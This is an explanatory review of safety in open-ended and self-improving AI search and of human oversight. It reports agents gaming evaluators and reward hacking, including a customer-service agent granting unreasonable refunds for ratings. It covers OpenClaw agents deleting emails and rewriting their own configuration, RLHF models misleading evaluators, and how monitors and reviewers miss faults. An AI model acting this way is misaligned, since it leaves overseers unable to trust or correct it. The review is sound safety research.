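In the memory experiment, a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving a workflow's coding results. The researchers then gave the agents harmful coding requests:

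| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an added safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions told the first agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the second to consider safety when combining answers. Both instructions improved safety, but neither restored it to its original level.

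Shao and colleagues found the drop in safety by testing the evolved workflow on harmful requests. They examined its answers and saw that the selection step could favour a more detailed answer even if it was more dangerous. Reading the workflow would probably not have revealed the problem, because generating three answers independently and selecting from them looks harmless. Coding scores could not have revealed it either, because they do not measure safety.

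Another of their experiments is closer to a gamed evaluator. A simulated customer-service agent stored its past actions and the ratings customers gave it. The researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The ratings would not have exposed the fault because they had encouraged it.

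When models trained themselves on coding tasks they had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Occasional tests may catch a gradual decline early, but after a sudden change like the one in the refund experiment, an agent can do a lot of harm before the next test.

Shao and colleagues tested tool-making with 25 cases, each with two tasks. An agent could make a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. Across eight language models, the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 65.5 per cent. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but only the worst model reached 76 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results and was also one of the models tested. It had the lowest unsafe rate, 56 per cent, but the next-best models had only one more unsafe case, so this is weak evidence of bias in the judge.

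Selecting agents by a score can improve behaviour that the score doesn't measure, as well as damage it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that improved over successive versions while researchers selected them only by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested the agents on 38 problems in writing fast code for graphics processors, a type of task the grade had not covered. Reward hacking declined in later versions, although the results don't show which changes were responsible.

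### What the overseers did

In the cases where it is clear how people discovered the fault, they compared the score with something else. Krcah watched the creatures, the GenProg researchers read the programs, and Feldt examined the simulator. In all three cases, a surprisingly good score had raised suspicion, but the fault could not be identified from the score alone. Ofria first saw the trouble in measurements that the search was not using for selection, as did Shao and colleagues.

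An overseer needs access to the artifacts, the logs and the evaluator, and enough knowledge to recognise an unreasonable result. In one project from the digital evolution collection, Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues used echoes from controlled explosions to infer the structure of underground rock. They were delighted when the search produced layouts that scored very high on a standard geological measure, but an expert dismissed the layouts as absurd.

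When people found a fault, they mostly changed the evaluator or the environment and ran the search again, which is a different kind of oversight from choosing parents. Krcah's second measure and Ofria's varied inputs both led to new exploits, so someone had to inspect the results after each repair. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated new agents without human intervention. People could examine a faulty agent afterwards, but by then it could already have been a parent.

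### How many cases go unreported

A case report can show that a failure is possible and how someone caught it, but not how common it is. The organisers of the digital evolution collection asked for stories on mailing lists and published 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions. They call it a "greatest hits" collection, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing similar happened.

The reports also can't include exploits that nobody noticed, and the number of reports doesn't show how many of those there were. Suppose researchers have noticed 30 exploits and reported them all. If they notice 90 per cent of exploits, they missed about three, but if they notice only 30 per cent, they missed 70.

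Unnoticed exploits are probably less dramatic than reported ones. People notice a tenfold jump in a score or an instant perfect solution, but a 5 per cent gain from an exploit looks like ordinary progress. The reported cases may therefore make exploits seem easier to spot than they are.

To measure how common the problem is, researchers have to check every result against a second standard, not just the suspicious ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study that did this for agents that repeatedly optimise code. On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, 73.8 per cent of optimisations improved the measure the agents were using without improving the real task. On ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design, the figure was 46.8 per cent. These rates apply to only two benchmarks, and some of the false gains may have come from chance or overfitting to the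 test cases rather than deliberate exploitation of a loophole. Still, they suggest that the anecdotes are not just rare accidents.

### Exploits as useful surprises

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents many of its stories as evidence of creativity. On this reading, a designer's intention is only a first guess at what is worth finding, and a search limited to it would find less.

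One team used MAP-Elites to evolve ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could cope with damage. They sorted the gaits into cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty, but the search filled it. A video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows. If the designers had excluded that cell as impossible, they would have missed a gait that might help a robot with damaged feet.

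Babak Hodjat's team was similarly surprised by an evolved program that selects which of several input signals to pass on. It seemed to have too few rules to work, so the team suspected a fault in the scoring and tested every possible input, but all the answers were correct. When they read the code, they found it relied on the order in which the system applied the rules, which made some rules unnecessary.

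An exploit that fails as a solution can also be useful. Feldt's braking programs were unusable on an aircraft, but they revealed a bug in the simulator. This contributed to his ideas about using evolution to test software, which became part of early work on search-based software engineering.

These examples are a good reason not to discard every unexpected result, but people still need to inspect such results because a surprising score can come from either a discovery or a fault. Hodjat's team could settle the question by testing every case. That is practical for a program with 11 yes-or-no inputs, which has 2,048 cases, but not for one with 64, which has more than 18 billion billion.

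## Theoretical arguments about steering an open-ended search

In the case reports, people found exploits after a search had produced them. Other researchers have asked how far anyone can steer an open-ended search in advance, and how long a judgement that it is safe can remain valid. They offer definitions, analogies and arguments but almost no experiments, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

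### Three levels of objectives

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels of aims in a search. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes avoiding harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. Agent incentives are the aims that agents come to pursue themselves, if the search produces agents that can learn.

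In an ordinary search, the explicit incentives are close to the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentives are often only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, supposing its ideal objective was beneficial general intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence by favouring organisms that survived and reproduced, which has no obvious connection with that objective. Humans then pursued their own aims. Hunger helped our ancestors get enough energy, but in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

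The same levels fit the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested, which came to associate refunds with high ratings:

| Level | Biological evolution | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | beneficial general intelligence | helpful and reasonable service |
| Explicit incentives | survival and reproduction | high ratings from customers |
| Agent incentives | hunger, sexual desire and other drives | giving refunds |

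Krcah's toppling creatures exploited a gap between the first two levels, and he responded by rewriting the score. A better score may not be enough for an agent that learns, because the agent can pursue something that accompanies the reward during training but not in other conditions.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such gap as a fault. People use birth control, question their own desires and build institutions that do nothing for their reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond evolution's incentives in this way. Much work on AI safety aims for the opposite, an AI that stays close to a carefully specified goal. The usual warning is about a very capable machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may be fundamentally in tension with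 this top-down approach.

The evolutionary example only weakly supports letting agents depart from their incentives, because the people judging the outcome hold the values it produced. Any agent with new values would probably approve of having acquired them. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are objectively correct, capable agents might reason their way to the same moral judgements as people. But they note that philosophers dispute moral realism, and an agent could recognise a moral truth without caring about it.

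### The designer as regulator

The designer of an open-ended search influences its products only indirectly, by setting incentives and conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to a regulator of an economy or an organisation that allocates research funds. They also imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could do great harm. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and what they may share, which seems likely to slow progress.

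The comparison fits the indirect way a designer exerts influence, but it understates the designer's power. A designer can stop a search, copy it and run the copies under different rules, which a regulator can't do with an economy. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, then splitting it into copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. If 20 copies all produced similar agents, the designer would have some reason to expect similar agents from the next copy, but if the agents varied widely, tests on the earlier copies would provide little reassurance about the next one.

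They also suggest training a controller to choose incentives that lead a search to a fully specified goal. That would show how well steering works when the goal is known, but people would still have to specify precisely what they want.

Ecoffet and colleagues contrast tame foxes with cane toads as evidence from outside computing. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process after they have emerged. Cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc without affecting the pest.

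The two cases differ in several ways, so they don't show which difference matters most. The fox breeders chose parents in every generation, kept the animals in captivity and selected for a trait they could see. The people who released the toads made one decision, after which the toads bred freely among other species. Repeated selection may keep a process under control, but captivity could explain the contrast equally well.

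Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. If foxes were tame only when someone was watching, a breeder would mistake them for tame foxes. Ofria had the same problem with digital organisms that replicated slowly only during his tests.

### Scalable interactive search

Ecoffet and colleagues propose bringing people back into the search to make it safer. A person could select parents, change the incentives during a run, stop an agent before it causes harm, or breed the finished agents further, as the fox breeders did. They cite Woolley and Stanley's maze experiment and ask whether human input could make a search's results safer as well as making the search more efficient. Since people are too slow to judge everything, researchers would first need to find out which kinds of input have the most effect for the time they take.

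The time required of people could differ enormously between these roles. Suppose a search runs for 1,000 generations of 100 agents, and a person needs a minute to assess each agent. Selecting every parent would take almost 1,700 hours. Reviewing the incentives for half an hour after every 50 generations would take ten hours. Breeding a finished agent for 30 more generations, with 12 candidates in each, would take six hours, but it would leave the main search unsupervised and could correct only faults that the breeder notices. A person can stop a dangerous agent in seconds, but only after someone has detected the danger.

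Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that models of human preferences, like the ones Christiano and colleagues trained, could supply some of the judgement, though a long search could exploit the models' errors.

Human review also comes too late if the evaluation itself does the damage, for example when a robot breaks during a test. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark for "selective discovery," in which a MAP-Elites search must find good solutions for a list of wanted cells without ever finding good ones for a list of forbidden cells. This could be hard because stepping stones are unpredictable. If the easiest route to a wanted design passes through a forbidden one, the search has to find another route or give up the design.

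These are all proposals for research. Ecoffet and colleagues say they can make few recommendations with confidence, and they leave open whether the tension between creativity and control has a good solution.

### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness in terms of an observer who watches a system produce artifacts one after another and tries to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the observer predicts artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. E stands for the average over chance. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

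Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The novelty condition means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, harder artifacts would always lie ahead. The learnability condition means that seeing more of the earlier artifacts always improves the observer's predictions. For example, suppose the average loss is 2T − t:

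| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 4 | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The losses rise along each row, so the system is novel, and fall down each column, so it is learnable.

An observer can satisfy both conditions and still get worse at predicting the next artifact. In this example, the loss on the next artifact is 5 after three artifacts and 12 after ten, and it keeps growing. If the loss were T − t instead, the system would also be open-ended, but the loss on the next artifact would always be 1. A person supervising the second system would have a much better chance of knowing what to expect.

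Hughes and colleagues use a television showing random noise to explain why they require both novelty and learnability. An observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, after which it is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each one can be a surprise, but the earlier channels don't help to predict the next, so the sequence isn't learnable.

Real observers will rarely improve after every artifact. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a looser version of learnability, in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise as the observer sees more artifacts. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

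The definition doesn't specify an observer, and the choice of observer can change whether a system counts as open-ended. A perfect Go player would find nothing new in the strategies of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself. An expert could keep learning from them, while an average player would eventually stop understanding how to use them.

An AI observer might have more memory than a person and keep learning after the person has stopped. In the example above, the AI's loss on artifact 6 might fall from 11 to 10 to 9 while a person's stayed at 11. If this pattern continued, the system would be open-ended for the AI but not for the person. Hughes and colleagues therefore give human observers priority for safety purposes.

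They add that if a system's products became too complex for people to oversee, the system would no longer be open-ended for people, because it would no longer be learnable. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't protect anyone, because the system could keep running after it stopped meeting the definition.

Learnability also guarantees less understanding than the word suggests, because it depends on what the loss measures. An observer who predicts only how fast evolved programs will run could keep improving without learning whether any of them leaks private data. An open-ended system also doesn't have to explore every possibility. Hughes and colleagues mention that amateurs can learn simple strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, so a person could learn a great deal from such a system without discovering its weaknesses.

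An AI observer whose judgements also steer the search is part of the system, and Hughes and colleagues call it a proxy observer. The search can then find artifacts that suit the proxy but mean nothing to people, which may have happened with the grey patterns in Earle and colleagues' archives. Hughes and colleagues want people to understand the artifacts and be able to direct the search, and they want the system to alert people to unexpected and important artifacts. They describe directing a search while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

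### When a safety judgement expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition and argue that a safety judgement made now may not cover what a system produces later. They write h(A) for the harm an artifact A would do, which is zero or more, and M_t for what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk of an artifact at time t is:

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

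An artifact is acceptable if its estimated risk is at most some limit ε. A safety judgement fails to last if there are times t < t′ < t* such that:

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

In other words, an earlier artifact is within the limit and a later one exceeds it.

This doesn't follow from novelty, even combined with learnability. Suppose a program can only compose tunes and play them at low volume, and the tunes become ever harder to predict. If none of them does any harm, h is always zero and the judgement that they are safe never expires. Another system could have the same prediction losses but produce software whose expected harm rises by 0.01 with each artifact. If the limit were 0.05, the sixth artifact would be the first to exceed it.

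The argument therefore depends on an assumption that links novelty to harm, for example that a search that keeps producing unfamiliar software will eventually produce something dangerous. Sheth and colleagues treat harm as a separate quantity. They also give a version of the condition for alignment with human values and acknowledge that it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

The formula also misses the most worrying case, in which an artifact looks safe now but turns out not to be. For example, an overseer might put the risk of a future artifact at 0.01 and, after seeing more of the search, raise the estimate to 0.2. The formula doesn't cover this case because both of its estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so it describes an observer who can already tell that the later artifact is too risky.

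If the overseer's estimates were accurate on average, they could rise from 0.01 to 0.2 or more for at most one artifact in 20, because more frequent rises would push the average above 0.01. That would still allow up to 500 such rises among 10,000 artifacts. Estimates are also likely to be less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of artifact, which is a better reason than the formula to connect novelty with risk.

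Sheth and colleagues support their argument with reports about OpenClaw, a software agent that people run on their own accounts and files. One OpenClaw agent deleted emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation, and its user could not stop it remotely. This case is mainly about a lost instruction, which could happen to an agent that never does anything new. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. This is a fairly good example of a judgement that expired, because the agent had changed the file someone would have checked.

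An overseer can sometimes limit harm without predicting the artifacts. Nobody could foresee the next picture on Picbreeder, but people could safely assume it would not delete any files. Sheth and colleagues therefore recommend sandboxes and limits on what a system can do in the real world. A fixed outer process, like the one around the hyperagents, serves the same purpose if the agents can't get out of it.

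Sheth and colleagues also propose limiting how much successive artifacts may differ, so people have less to review at each step. But small changes can still add up. If each new program may differ from its parent by ten lines, then after 50 generations a program could differ from the last checked version by 500 lines. The limit would work better if it applied to the distance from the last checked version, because the search would then have to wait for another check when it reached the limit.

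### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety in an open-ended system necessarily makes the third worse. Speed is how fast the system makes new artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm. They describe the trade-off as structural, but they don't define a scale for any of the three or prove that the conflict is unavoidable.

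A better evaluator could make a search faster and safer without reducing its novelty. Suppose 2 per cent of the programs that a search makes are harmful, and a team checks 20 programs an hour and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones. If the search waits for the team, an average of 0.04 harmful programs get through each hour. An automatic evaluator that checks 100 programs an hour and catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones would make the search five times as fast and reduce that average to 0.02. The search could keep making the same kinds of program, so novelty wouldn't have to fall.

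The result depends on whether one measures safety as harm per artifact or harm per hour. If the evaluator caught only 95 per cent of harmful programs, each program would be half as likely as before to be harmful and get through, but 0.1 harmful programs would get through each hour because the search would be making many more programs. Anyone testing the claim would have to choose a measure first.

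A weaker version of the claim is true almost by definition. Once a system is doing as well as its evaluator and resources allow, it can improve one quality only by worsening another. This leaves open how close existing systems are to that limit and how far better evaluators could move it.

A good evaluator may also become less reliable as the search moves on to unfamiliar programs. If the evaluator's catch rate fell from 99 to 90 per cent, 0.2 harmful programs would get through each hour, five times as many as with the original team. Sheth and colleagues' claim is most plausible as a warning about such cases.

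Their evidence for the trade-off is the growth of OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry grew to over 5,400 skills, which are add-ons that give agents new abilities, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures are consistent with growth outpacing safety, but they don't show that speed caused the vulnerabilities, because there is no comparison with a slower project.

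Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperation without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a less constrained setting, and that agents can also cooperate in ways that make failures worse. Others point out that open-ended search can improve safety by finding varied attacks on a model before its release. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.

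The hardest objection is that safety constraints on an open-ended system may not work, or may remove the creativity that made it worth building. Sheth and colleagues reply that they are asking for early safety analysis, not broad limits on development, which answers the worry about excessive restriction. But if the constraints don't work, early analysis can only reveal the problem, and their demand that safety come before deployment would then imply not deploying such systems.

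### Automating the search or sharing the research

Researchers also disagree about how much of the search people should do themselves. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposes automating as much as possible. An AI-generating algorithm would search for general AI, meaning AI at least roughly as smart as people. It would design neural networks' structure, learning algorithms, and training environments. Clune contrasts this with the manual path, where researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then have to combine dozens or hundreds of them.

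People would still choose the materials and incentives, but their influence would be as indirect as a regulator's. In one of Clune's suggestions, the algorithm rewards a new environment if it is neither too easy nor too hard and agents trained elsewhere learn it faster than beginners do. Such an algorithm doesn't have to be open-ended, since it could stop once it produced an AI that passed a chosen test.

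Clune argues from the history of machine learning, in which learned components have repeatedly replaced ones that people designed. From around 2012, for example, networks that learned their own visual features outperformed systems with hand-designed features. But researchers could measure success there by counting correctly classified images. The trend is a good reason to automate the search for solutions to a measurable problem, but it gives much less reason to expect a search to produce values that nobody knows how to measure.

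He also points out that evolution, a simple process, has already produced general intelligence. This shows that such a process can work, but evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and nobody was trying to steer it towards a safe result.

Clune considers his approach more dangerous than the manual path. People would have less control, and the resulting AI would probably be harder to understand and less likely to share human values. A search that rewarded agents for defeating one another might favour deception or violence. He also thinks progress could come suddenly, so a researcher might not realise that an experiment had the right ingredients until it had succeeded. He calls for safety research specific to these algorithms but thinks the benefits of pursuing the algorithms outweigh the risks. He adds that society would probably pursue the fastest path to general AI anyway, and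 that it is better to know about the dangers.

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue for keeping people in the research by building AI specifically to work with human researchers on choosing problems, creating benchmarks, designing and running experiments, and analysing errors. People and AI would also develop safety methods together. Weston and Foerster call this co-improvement because people are supposed to gain knowledge and ability as well.

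They claim that co-improvement would be faster and safer than letting AI improve itself autonomously. They argue that people and AI currently have different strengths, and that AI could become a better research partner if developers worked on that skill, as they did with coding. People who take part at every step would also have more chances to steer the work.

They offer no experiment that compares the two approaches. Their case for speed is strongest while people still contribute something the AI can't, but they expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. At some point, waiting for a person may slow the research down, giving a laboratory that cares mainly about speed a reason to stop waiting. Safety would then be the only justification for the delay. Researchers could test both claims by giving matched teams the same computing budget, with and without human participation, and measuring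 how quickly each team progresses and how many planted faults it misses.

The two proposals may also have the same outcome. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, and they want people to remain a necessary part of all kinds of decisions. Such a system would no longer need people to make progress, so only a rule or a deliberate design choice could keep them necessary to those decisions.

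Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, explains why a rule might not be enough when an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one again. He thinks human involvement is essential to good judgement in this process, but that the speed and complexity of the process could make involvement difficult even if the AI tried to help. People might be required to approve each step but approve it without understanding it, because the AI argued that it was safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled someone high-risk, and doubts that the judge would often overrule the computer.

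He is also sceptical of leaving the whole problem of AI safety to AI systems that do the research themselves. If people build such a system and then withdraw, building it is the last safety work they do, and they have to live with any mistakes in it. Co-improvement would give people more opportunities to correct mistakes before they withdraw. But if they later handed the research over completely, they would still have to get that last step right.

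## Studies of people as overseers

Researchers can test Conitzer's doubt that a judge would often overrule a computer. For decades they have studied people who supervise automated systems, mostly in settings such as aviation and medicine where the machine does a fixed job. Studies of people who supervise AI agents are newer and fewer. None of the studies below involved an open-ended search, so their results apply to such searches only by analogy.

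### Attention, over-reliance and loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews later research and argues that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them.

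Overseers' attention suffers first, because they have to follow an agent's plan, tools and messages, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People who have to approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. It resembles user fatigue in interactive evolution, but a tired overseer may let a harmful action through, which is more serious than a Picbreeder user breeding a dull picture or quitting.

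People also rely on machines too much. They accept wrong suggestions, and they agree more readily with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second shortcut would have approved GenProg's sorting program, which passed its tests by returning an empty list. (Samir Passi co-wrote both the study and the review, so they are not independent.)

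The evidence on lost skill is more indirect. The review cites an observational study from several medical centres on whether doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. The observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes at the centres, and brain activity during writing is weak evidence of whether someone could spot a bad essay.

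Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", which goes further than the evidence supports. Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task rather than people who spent months checking an AI. Their evidence that supervising agents is tedious includes a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. Such accounts show that some people find the work numbing, but not how many people do or how soon it becomes numbing.

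Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they haven't observed a complete one. If developers train an agent on its overseers' approvals, and the overseers are tired, the agent may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. A long search can exploit a model judge's errors in much the same way.

### A disputed test of misled evaluators

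Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Christiano and colleagues had earlier applied the same method to robots and games. People then judged the models' answers without knowing whether they came from before or after the training.

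For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions or problems, and Wen and colleagues knew the right answers. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on general preferences between chatbot replies and once on people's judgements of similar answers. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

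| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | rose by 18.3 points |

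The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved more of their answers. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their counter-evidence as partial, but think the bugs alone are enough to put the conclusions in doubt.

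The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does to a model, but it may still be informative about people. If the bugs affected only the training, the evaluators did approve those wrong answers at those rates, and a search that exploits a weak evaluator could produce similarly convincing mistakes. Chandna and colleagues also limit their scepticism to training on annotators' ratings, which they distinguish from feedback from a product's users.

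### Code review after output doubled

People at work have to decide how closely to look, even without the artificial time limits of an experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured progress by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.

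The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI, and review had changed as well:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
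| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. If all these figures share a baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 pull requests the company previously handled.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval isn't proof of inattention, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say. But on the same assumption about the baseline, the number of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer rose by only about two thirds, while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled.

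The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed stable or fell slightly. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The human reviews the company lost may have contributed little, or the faults may take longer to appear. The measures can't distinguish these explanations because they miss outages, undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

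The study covers a single company, which gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and did not assign those tools at random. It is still the best evidence here of what happens to review when machines produce more than people can read, because it records what reviewers did over many months rather than what they reported doing.

### Helping people pay attention

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of support for overseers:

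| Kind of support | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. |
| Choosing which decisions need people | The agent asks for approval only when a decision requires human judgement. |
| Monitoring the oversight | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the overseer catches. |
| Training | Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. |
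| Scheduling | Overseers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks. |
| Role design | Overseers gain nothing by approving, and no output target discourages them from looking closely. |

The company that He and colleagues studied did the opposite of the last suggestion. Management tracked a target that counted merged changes, so engineers who spent time on a colleague's code had less time to work toward it.

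Some of these supports have been studied in other settings. The review cites a 2021 experiment in which people relied less on a machine's wrong advice when the program made them think first. Participants may also have liked those versions less, so a company that designs for user satisfaction could remove the features that help. Airport security already uses planted errors by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays, and researchers have examined how well the results measure a screener's performance.

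Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposals on people who supervise agents. Their two new proposals are to track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise and whether an agent's writing style changes as its overseer tires. The researchers acknowledge that recording overseers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever an employer measures. For example, a reviewer whose employer measures reading time could leave a document open while at lunch.

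They also reply to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act. This difference makes the task harder but doesn't show that people can't learn it, and only a study that followed overseers over time could settle the question. They reply more persuasively to the second objection, that better interfaces will solve the problem. Better explanations and logs would help, but they can also increase misplaced trust, and no interface can relieve exhaustion or supply expertise that the overseer lacks. The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, which they say relies on advances nobody has demonstrated.

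### What one reviewer can catch

Even an alert and expert reviewer has limited time. Suppose that a search produces 1,000 candidates a day, that 1 per cent of them, or ten, are faulty, and that one reviewer can check 40. Assume for now that the reviewer recognises every fault in the candidates they check. The number of faults they find depends on how they choose the 40:

| What the reviewer checks | Further assumption | Faulty candidates found per day, on average |
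|---|---|---|
| 40 at random | none | 0.4 |
| The 40 top scorers | faults have no effect on scores | 0.4 |
| The 40 top scorers | five of the ten faults lift candidates into the top 40, and the other five don't | 5 |
| The 40 top scorers | every fault keeps a candidate out of the top 40 | 0 |
| 40 of the candidates that a monitor flags | the monitor flags 80% of faulty candidates and 5% of sound ones | 5.6 |
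| 40 of the candidates that a monitor flags | it flags 80% of faulty candidates and 20% of sound ones | 1.6 |
| 40 of the candidates that a monitor flags | it flags 30% of faulty candidates and 5% of sound ones | 2.3 |

On an average day, the first monitor flags eight faulty candidates and 49.5 sound ones, or 57.5 in total. The reviewer has time to check 40 of these, chosen at random, and so finds 40/57.5 of the eight faults, or about 5.6. The monitor misses two other faults, and about 2.4 more are among the flagged candidates that nobody reviews.

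Random checking finds few faults, and on about two days in three it finds none, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how common faults are. After 25 days the reviewer would have checked 1,000 candidates and found about ten faults. Neither of the other methods can provide that estimate alone, because both cover only an unrepresentative part of the output.

Reviewing the top scorers works well if faults raise scores, as they did when Krcah's toppling creatures outscored his jumpers. It is also enough if people use only the top 40 and the search discards the rest. But an open-ended search keeps many lower-scoring candidates as possible stepping stones, so a candidate with a fault that nobody checked could become the ancestor of a later top scorer.

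A monitor can also get worse without anyone noticing. If its catch rate falls from 80 to 30 per cent as the programs become less familiar, flags fall only slightly, from 57.5 to 52.5 a day, while the faults the reviewer finds drop from 5.6 to 2.3. The search would then seem safer to a manager who sees only the number of faults found.

The reviewer could set aside five of the 40 checks for candidates that the monitor had passed, but at the lower catch rate these would find a missed fault only about once every 27 days. Planting 100 known faults would reveal the problem in a day without using any of the reviewer's time, provided the planted faults resembled the real ones. The resemblance matters because Wen and colleagues tried a detector that was almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it did no better than chance on their own models. The bugs in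 their training weaken this result too, but a monitor may still catch only the kinds of fault its designers thought of.

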